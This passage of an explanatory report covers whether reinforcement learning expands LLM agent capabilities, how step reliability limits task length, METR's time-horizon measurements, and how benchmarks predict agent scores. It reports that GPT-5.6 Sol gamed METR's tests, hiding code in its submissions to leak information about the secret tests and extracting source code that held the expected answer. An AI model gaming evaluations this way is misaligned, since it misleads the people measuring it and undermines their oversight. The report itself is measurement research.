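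Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. For example, a base model might solve problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. If the trained model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B, average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but pass@256 drops from nearly 100% to 50%.

A model can also guess the right answer to a maths problem if it gets enough attempts. To check for this, the researchers read chains of thought for the hardest problems that each model had solved. In primary school maths, the base model had produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. They also found that, on two competition problems, the base model already gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. They conclude that training made existing kinds of reasoning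 more frequent but added no fundamentally new ones.

By contrast, a small model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model at every k. This makes sense because imitation can show a model solutions it would almost never have written, while reinforcement learning works only with text the model produces.

Later results complicate this conclusion. Longer reinforcement learning has reportedly expanded what models can solve, a possibility Yue and colleagues had left open. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher scores at both k = 1 and k = 256 for several families of models. In its method, a teacher guides the model on problems at or beyond the model's limit, and reinforcement learning then makes the new solutions reliable. Because the new material came from the teacher, this result is more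 consistent with the original finding than it first appears.

The limit that a model's capability sets also depends on how many attempts are counted. A language model gives almost every text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve nearly every problem. This matters especially for agents. Suppose a task takes 20 decisions in a row and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 90 million attempts. If training raises the 40% to 80%, it will succeed about once in 90. Training has then made the task feasible in practice, even though the model already made each correct decision often.

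### The same test with tools

Yue and colleagues suggested that training over many turns in an environment might get past the limit they had found. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this in April 2026. They extended pass@k to pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each run has at most T rounds of interaction. If n runs with this limit include c successes, the estimate is:

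pass@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random all failed.

The second number matters because extra attempts can't always replace extra turns. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up who the director is and then search for that person. If each run allows only one search, the agent still has to guess, even with 1,000 runs.

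The researchers gave a model with 7 billion parameters a simple search tool and trained it in two ways on the same 200 problems. One version imitated expert trajectories, and the other learned by GRPO, with a reward only for a correct final answer. They then gave each version 64 runs at every test question, with up to five rounds of searching where the tool was available. These are the numbers of questions, out of 100, that each version solved at least once:

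| Type of question | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues focus on the last row. On a single attempt, the model scored 36.3% before reinforcement learning and 33.5% after it. With more attempts, the trained model scored higher, the opposite of the pattern in the maths experiments. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

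The evidence for this is weak. The trained version solved five questions that the original model never solved, and lost one. If each of those six questions had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Neither kind of training included any maths, so the changes in the maths row give an idea of the noise. Reinforcement learning gained three problems and lost three, and imitation gained five. Failing all 64 runs also doesn't show that a model can't solve a question, because a model that succeeds in 1% of runs would do so more than half the time.

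The original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been through post-training, so it isn't a base model in this report's sense either. The experiment therefore compares some post-training with more post-training, and can't show whether reinforcement learning takes an agent beyond what it learned in pretraining.

The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is more convincing. On the dependent searches, reinforcement learning solved nine questions that imitation didn't, and imitation solved one that reinforcement learning didn't. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. But imitation may have done worse because of the particular examples used. The researchers constructed the expert trajectories from the dataset's own notes on which facts support each answer. After training on them, the model produced about 15 different sequences of searches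 per question in 64 runs, down from 40 before training, whereas after reinforcement learning it produced around 45. Kuaishou's much larger and more varied set of examples had raised agent scores by 20 to 30 points.

Zhai and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved results by making the agent somewhat better at getting from two rounds of searches to a correct answer. It didn't teach the agent to make longer chains of searches, since both versions stopped gaining much after two rounds. The researchers describe the improvement as a reweighting of strategies the model already had, which is close to what Yue and colleagues found in maths. It counts as an expansion of the model's limit only if that limit is defined as what the model can solve in 64 attempts.

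### Where trained agents improve

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, November 2026) used the same measure on four other tasks. One is FrozenLake, a game where the agent has to cross a grid without falling into a hole. The others involve writing programs (DeepCoder-MT), calling tools (BFCL) and querying databases (InterCode-SQL). The trained agents stayed ahead of the original models as the number of attempts grew. This is better evidence of expansion than the five questions in the earlier experiment, because the pattern appeared on several tasks.

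The advantage depended on how many turns the agents had, however. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts, before and after GRPO training:

| Task | Quarter of the turns, before | Quarter of the turns, after | All turns, before | All turns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
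| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

Training raised every score by 4 to 13 points when the model had all the turns, but helped on none of the tasks when it had only a quarter of them. With a quarter of the turns, the larger Qwen3-8B's score on the programming task dropped even more, from 42.8% to 31.5%.

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues stopped runs partway through and had both versions of Qwen3-4B choose the next action from the same state, 16 times each. In FrozenLake they calculated the exact value of every move, and in the programming task they scored the code by the share of tests it passed. The trained version chose better on average in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake states and 46.8% of the programming states.

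When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the decision, however, the trained version chose better in 65.7% of the FrozenLake states and 67.3% of the programming states. It also completed the task from there more often, with success rates of 51.3% against 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% in programming. So training mostly made the agent better at recovering from errors, which matters more as tasks get longer.

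The reward probably explains this. A run that starts badly and recovers gets the same reward as one that goes well from the start, so the reward does little to encourage careful first moves. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole runs rose steadily while the quality of individual steps slowly declined. The step scores may slightly underrate the trained agent here, because a rough draft that passes few tests can still be useful if it reveals a bug. This problem doesn't apply to FrozenLake, where the calculation takes later moves into account.

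Zhu and colleagues got better results by varying the number of turns at random during training and telling the model how many it had. With a quarter of the turns, Qwen3-4B solved 37.6% of the FrozenLake tasks and 38.1% of the programming tasks, more than before any training. With all its turns, it did at least as well as the ordinary trained version. Exact rewards for each move also helped in FrozenLake. In the tool-calling task, where such rewards could not be calculated, methods that estimated the value of individual steps brought no clear benefit under tight limits.

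An agent trained in the ordinary way may therefore be a poor choice for tasks where mistakes can't be undone, such as transferring money or deleting records. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks wouldn't reveal this weakness.

### What Christiano and Habryka expected

In 2023, before o1 and DeepSeek-R1, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka disagreed about how much end-to-end optimisation, which trains the whole system on its results, would matter. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected capable agents to come from chain-of-thought and from dividing tasks into parts that people can understand. He considered such agents unusually safe, partly because people could follow their work. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy". Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the fastest way to build agents was to "just do more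 end-to-end training on complicated environments", and expected detailed scaffolding to matter much less.

Habryka was closer to the truth about training. R1-Zero's 62-point gain on competition maths was more than marginal, though the task was to give single answers, not to act in an environment. In the studies above, reinforcement learning on agent tasks produced smaller gains, mostly 2 to 13 points, but these studies used small models and modest amounts of training. He was also largely right about scaffolds, since METR found that a plain loop did about as well as the much more elaborate Claude Code.

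Christiano predicted that trained agents would still reason in steps that at least appear understandable, break tasks into sensible parts and use tools made for people. Current coding agents do all of this. He also gave a 50% chance that splitting a task among separate calls to a model, each with only part of the context, would clearly help about as much as chain-of-thought. The evidence on this is mixed, since subagents helped a lot on Anthropic's search problems but METR saw no benefit from them on its own tasks.

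Habryka expected more of the reasoning to move inside the model, where people can't read it. Recent models have become better at solving maths problems without writing out the steps, and R1-Zero mixed languages in its written reasoning. Both support his prediction, but the best agents still write a lot of readable text as they work, so it has come true only in part.

Christiano also thought that models had learned to use chain-of-thought almost entirely by copying human reasoning, not from reinforcement learning that taught them new strategies. The experiments by Yue and colleagues fit this view quite well, since most of the reasoning they examined was already present before reinforcement learning. He seems to have been more accurate about where the ability came from than about how much models could gain from making it reliable.

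## How step reliability limits the length of task an agent can finish

Reliability matters more for an agent than for a model that answers single questions, because each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones. Answering 99% of questions correctly is an excellent exam result, but an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes will fail more than half of all 70-step tasks.

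### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that success at one step doesn't affect the next, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p multiplied by itself t times:

P(success) = p^t

Setting this equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives t · ln(p) = ln(s). The horizon length, the number of steps at which the agent's chance of success drops to s, is therefore:

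H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, ln(s) is −0.693. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an ln(p) of −0.01005, so its horizon is 69 steps, rounded up. The horizon is 139 steps at 99.5% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. When accuracy is this high, ln(p) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising step accuracy from 80% to 80.5% adds about a tenth of a step to the horizon, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% adds about 69 steps. Both improvements appear as a half-point gain on a benchmark of single questions.

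Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued from similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". For any p below 1, p^t does go to zero as the number of steps t grows, but an agent with 99.99% accuracy per step would have a horizon of about 6,900 steps, more than most tasks need. The practical question is therefore how high p can get.

It also matters whether a single error really ruins the task. Suppose the agent notices and repairs half of its errors before they do any harm. Only the other half are fatal, so an agent with 99% accuracy fails as rarely as one with 99.5% accuracy and no repairs. In general, if the agent repairs a share c of its errors, its horizon is about 1/(1 − c) times as long. These are the horizons at a 50% success rate:

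| Step accuracy | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 139 | 693 |
| 99.5% | 139 | 277 | 1,386 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 1,386 | 6,932 |

An agent that makes one error every hundred steps but repairs nine out of ten errors can therefore finish tasks as long as an agent that makes one error every thousand steps and repairs none. Zhu and colleagues found that agents recovered from errors better after reinforcement learning, which should let them finish longer tasks even if they make errors just as often.

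The table slightly overstates how well an agent does, because repairs take extra steps that can also go wrong, and the agent has to notice the error first. Errors are fairly easy to notice when a test fails, as in the web shop example, but much harder when the agent has misread a customer's request. Some errors, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone.

### Keeping a running sum

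When an agent fails a real task, it is hard to tell whether it chose a bad plan, lacked knowledge or slipped while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only the third kind of failure is possible. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. The dictionary gives the model all the knowledge it needs, and the sequence of words serves as the plan.

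The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen3 and three of Gemma3, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of them, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model started close to 100%, so it must have become less accurate as it went on.

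Larger models lasted for clearly more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to level off. This is good evidence for part 3 of the claim, that the underlying model's capability mainly determines how well an agent performs. The prompt contains all the knowledge this task needs, so size apparently makes a model more dependable at work that a smaller one can already do, as well as more knowledgeable.

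The researchers then tested the models on parts of the task separately. The models made almost no errors when looking up numbers or adding two given numbers, even over many turns. Their accuracy declined slowly when they added each new number to a running total, and the full task, which combines the total with the look-ups, was harder still. So the main difficulty was keeping track of a changing total while doing something else.

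### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy might fall during a run because the context gets longer. Sinha and colleagues suspected that models also become more likely to make mistakes after they have already made some, an effect they call self-conditioning. To separate the two causes, they gave each model a fabricated history of its own earlier turns, with a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

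Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. The drop was smaller in larger models. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history. But their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

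A likely explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to produce the most plausible continuation of a text, and after many wrong sums, that is another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, which usually helps them but doesn't help here.

Reasoning models did not have this problem. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models more towards correct results than plausible continuations. Or it may help that the software removes earlier thoughts from the context, so the model processes each turn afresh.

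Gemma3 models prompted to write a chain of thought still became less accurate after a history with errors. This bears on part 2, the claim that a loop can turn a model into an agent if the model benefits from chain-of-thought. The Gemma3 models did benefit from written reasoning on this task, but they still had a weakness that matters in any long loop. This test is less clean than the others, though, because the researchers had to write the flawed reasoning in the histories artificially.

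Two other remedies had mixed results:

- **Checking earlier work.** When the prompt told the models to recheck the total in every turn, Gemma3 improved at first but then ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new errors while checking.
- **Deleting old turns.** Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped a lot. It works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs, while a coding agent may still need a file that it read 50 steps ago.

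Self-conditioning probably happens in ordinary agents too. Sinha and colleagues reviewed a published collection of annotated failed runs and estimate that something similar was involved in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates depend on the researchers' judgement, and an agent can also repeat itself because it can't find a better action.

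### Hundreds of steps in one reply

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and asked only for the final sum. They looked for the largest number of words at which a model was still right at least 80% of the time. These were the results in 2025:

| Model | Steps in a single reply |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, answering directly | Fewer than 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | More than 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
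| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If GPT-5's errors were independent, its count would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. The 80% threshold is stricter than the usual 50%, so these counts can't be compared directly with the horizons above.

DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, so better pretraining can't explain the gap between them. The models that answered directly also completed many more steps when prompted to reason, so part of the gap comes from writing out the reasoning rather than from the extra training. The comparison fits part 3 only if capability includes what a model gains from post-training and from writing out its reasoning.

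A transformer could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel, so a future model might learn to do it without written steps. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a chain of small matrix multiplications, which probably can't be done in parallel. No model that answered directly could multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again helped a great deal.

An agent would use a calculator or a short program for such sums. The experiments are useful because they measure how long a model can follow a plan without making a mistake, and an agent must do the same when the steps are tool calls.

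### The same steps inside a longer task

Thinking protected the Qwen3 models from their earlier errors, but it doesn't make step accuracy constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested reasoning models on chains of simple calculations. Each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another, using numbers from two lists in the prompt. Every problem came in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps.

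Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times each in two versions, one that ended after 24 steps and one that continued. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter version and 573 of 800 runs of the longer one, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. Under the simple formula, the two numbers should have been about equal. With gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, Zhao compared 48 steps with 96 and found a larger drop of 31.5 percentage points.

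For Qwen3-8B, nearly all of the drop came from the longer lists, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more results while keeping the lists the same made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, about half of the drop came from the longer lists.

Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct result of step 24. The error rate fell back to about the level of a short task. A scaffold could similarly divide a long job into parts and start each with a clean context, but it would need a way to check each intermediate result before passing it on. Zhao's models took no actions, so the size of the effect may differ for agents.

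### How METR measures the length of a task

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing real tasks, since one agent may fix a bug in 5 long steps and another in 50 short ones. METR's time horizon uses human working time instead. The method, described on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, works like this:

1. METR pays experienced professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses estimates.
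2. The agent attempts each task six times. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. Take an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1. The curve gives it a 50% chance on a one-hour task, 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task.

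A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by an employee who knows the code.

### Do agents have a half-life?

METR's data can be used to check the simple formula against realistic tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute of human work that a task contains. This is the same formula, p^t, with t counting minutes instead of steps. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, the chance of failing at a given moment is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, the success rate falls exponentially as tasks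 get longer, as a radioactive substance decays over time, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life.

This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts how far an agent's horizon shrinks when people need more reliable results:

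| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 1/3 |
| 90% | About 1/7 |
| 99% | About 1/70 |

METR measured a 50% success rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks that take humans 59 minutes, and 80% on tasks that take 15 minutes. The second length is about a quarter of the first. A constant failure rate predicts about a third, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The constant rate fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter.

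People's success rate seemed to fall more slowly as tasks got longer. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better at recovering from mistakes, but Ord pointed out that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant failure rate.

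In February 2026, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter k. This parameter is 1 if the hazard rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

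The difference matters most far from the 50% mark. With a constant hazard rate, an agent with a five-hour time horizon would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to about four minutes. With a k of 0.6, that limit drops to about 15 seconds, but the agent's chance of finishing a ten-hour task rises from 25% to 35%. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, so Ord concludes that nobody really knows how long 99% horizons are. METR doesn't report them because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

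Zhao has since shown that a declining curve doesn't establish a declining hazard rate. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 90% chance. The agent succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks. It succeeds on 81% of easy two-hour tasks and 1% of hard ones, or 41% overall. The chance of failure per hour is constant within each task, but the overall rate falls from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second because most tasks that reach the second hour are easy.

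Repeated runs of the same tasks help separate these explanations. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, an agent will keep failing the same ones, and if they are all equally hard, its failures will be scattered across them. Zhao checked this with METR's repeated runs and found no sign of a falling hazard rate. For several of the strongest models, the data suggested a rising one.

But this conclusion holds only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task, and Zhao's experiment with the calculations shows that this kind of assumption can fail. It is therefore still unclear whether agents become more or less error-prone during a real task. The simple formula is a good guide to how much a lower error rate helps, but not to an agent's chances of finishing tasks much shorter or longer than its 50% horizon.

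### One success and consistent success

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent always solves half of the tasks, or that it solves every task half of the time. METR reports that actual results fall between the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

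Nguyen and Fithian, whose analysis Zhao cites, found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. About 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. So many of the failures would recur on another attempt, because the agent lacks something the task requires or the task itself is broken.

Other failures are due to chance, and they matter to anyone who needs the agent to succeed every time. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. Averaged over the models, this length was between 2.3 and 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary time horizon. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the hazard rate were constant, because succeeding in four runs would then be as likely as succeeding in one run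 of a task four times as long.

By this measure, a model with a time horizon of five hours would have a consistent horizon of a little over two hours. At that length, it would still fail at least one of four attempts on half of the tasks.

### The trend and the latest values

METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found the same average over the whole period, 196 days. Growth had been faster in recent years, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These are some of its estimates:

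| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

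In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says her January forecast was much too conservative. She had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March METR, where she works, had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

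Under the simple formula, the horizon can keep doubling at a constant pace with small and shrinking improvements in accuracy. Accuracy has to rise from 98.9% to 99.5% for the horizon to grow from 64 steps to 128, but only from 99.89% to 99.95% for it to grow from 640 to 1,280. The error rate halves in both cases. To sustain the trend, developers therefore have to keep halving the rate of fatal errors, whether models make fewer mistakes or get better at repairing them, but this doesn't require sudden jumps in what models can do.

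A time horizon measures a model and its scaffold together. METR found little difference between its own scaffolds and commercial ones, so most of this growth probably comes from the models. But the growth includes the effects of post-training, so the trend can't show how much of it pretraining alone would have produced.

### A measure that ran out of long tasks

By spring 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks in METR's set. In May, METR added a notice to its page saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. With so few long tasks, a few results can greatly shift the end of the curve. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

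Estimates of time horizons also became more sensitive to technical choices. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and those for older models by less.

The clearest example is GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated for OpenAI in June. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in its plain ReAct scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

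| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR usually counts such runs as failures, but this may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It thought the model was not far ahead of its competitors, judging by other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

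The trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the time horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the calculation included people's failed attempts. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

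A tenfold increase in task length may not always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This similarity in difficulty may account for some of the early growth in the trend.

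METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work because they are self-contained and a computer can score most of them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's chart. He calculates that, at a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from his method, because he derives the extrapolated figures from the models' general benchmark scores rather than from METR's measurements of those models. But a good part of it is probably real, because METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

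The November update added much longer tasks and some that have no automatic check. In one of these, models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff judged the results and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

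## How well general capability predicts agent performance

Part 3 of the claim is that the underlying model's capability mainly determines how well an agent performs. Researchers can test this by measuring models' capability with exam questions, maths problems and short programming exercises, then checking whether the models that do well on these also make the best agents.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

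A model takes many tests, and principal component analysis is a standard way to find the main patterns in the results. Here is an invented table of four models and three tests:

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 34 | 26 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 32 | 48 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 68 | 52 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 66 | 74 | 70 |

The analysis first finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. In this table, that sum gives all three tests the same weight, so the first component amounts to the average. It accounts for 90% of the variation, so someone who knew only the averages could reconstruct most of the table. The second component must be uncorrelated with the first and capture as much of the remaining variation as possible. Here it is the gap between maths and code, which favours maths in models A and C and code in models B and D, and it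 accounts for the other 10%.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed real scores in this way, using results from 77 base models in 21 families on eight benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, common sense, maths and programming. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and was roughly a weighted average of all the tests, so they called it general capability. Adding a component for reasoning and one for programming brought the total to about 97%.

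Other researchers have found a similar pattern with different data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac, in an earlier study reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found a general factor that accounted for 65.6%. The share depends on which models and tests researchers include, but they have repeatedly found a large common factor.

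### Predicting GPT-4's agent scores

Ruan and colleagues used this pattern to predict how models would do on harder tasks. Their method uses three equations, in which m is a model, f is its family and S_m is the list of the model's scores on the main components.

The model's error B on an ordinary benchmark i is a weighted sum of its capabilities:

B_im ≈ γ_i · S_m

Its capabilities grow with the logarithm of C, the number of calculations in its pretraining:

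S_m ≈ θ_f · log(C_m) + ν_f

Its error rate E on a harder task depends on the same capabilities, through an S-shaped curve:

σ⁻¹(E_m) ≈ β · S_m + α

Here σ⁻¹(E) is ln(E / (1 − E)), and the other Greek letters are weights and constants that the researchers estimate from data. The curve has to be S-shaped because a score can't go above 100% or below zero. An improvement in capability that raises a model's success rate from 50% to 73% would raise a rate of 90% only to 96%.

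In the compute equation, every tenfold increase in C adds the same amount of capability within a family. The equation has separate constants for each family because some families gain more capability than others from the same compute. The other two equations are the same for all models, so Ruan and colleagues could pool models from many developers and make predictions for GPT-4 from its ordinary benchmark scores, even though OpenAI had not published its training compute.

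They tested this on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, using post-trained models. They fitted the curve to all but the best 10% of the models, then used it to predict the scores of that top 10%. The predictions for GPT-4 on both collections, and for Claude 2 on AgentBench, were accurate, even though these models scored more than 10 points above the models used to fit the curve. Scores on short programming exercises had a large weight in both predictions. General knowledge also mattered for AgentBench, and primary school maths for AgentBoard.

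This was the first systematic evidence for part 3, and it is good evidence that models don't change in some unexplained way when they start to act. But the top 10% is only a few models. The method also used all three components, so two models with the same general capability could get different predictions if one was better at programming. The result therefore shows that ordinary tests predict agent scores, which is a slightly weaker claim than that general capability predicts them.

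### A hundred questions in place of an agent benchmark

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with much newer models. They wanted a cheaper alternative to agent benchmarks, which can cost thousands of dollars to run on a single model. They collected results for 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 19 non-agentic benchmarks with about 60,000 questions in total. They then looked for 100 questions whose results would predict a model's score on an agent benchmark.

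The four agent benchmarks were GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal and SWT-Bench. In SWE-bench Multimodal, the problem reports include images such as screenshots, and in SWT-Bench, the agent has to write a test that exposes a bug. All the models ran in the OpenHands scaffold, so differences between scaffolds could not affect the results.

The prediction itself is a simple regression:

predicted agent score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

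Each x is the model's result on one question, and each w is a weight chosen to make the predictions fit the known agent scores as closely as possible. Choosing the questions is difficult because, with 60,000 questions and so few models, many will match the agent scores by chance. Song and colleagues demonstrated the problem using Lasso, a standard method that chooses the questions and the weights together. On SWE-bench Verified, Lasso almost perfectly reproduced the scores of the models it was fitted to. For other models, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was only 0.15, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

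PACE therefore chooses the questions before it fits the weights, and it rates each question separately. It selects one group of questions because they rank the models in nearly the same order as the agent benchmark does. For the second group, it also uses how much each question contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of results, much as principal component analysis would. It makes one prediction from each group and combines the two.

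To test the method, Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, chose the questions and weights using the other 13, and predicted the score of the missing one:

| Agent benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
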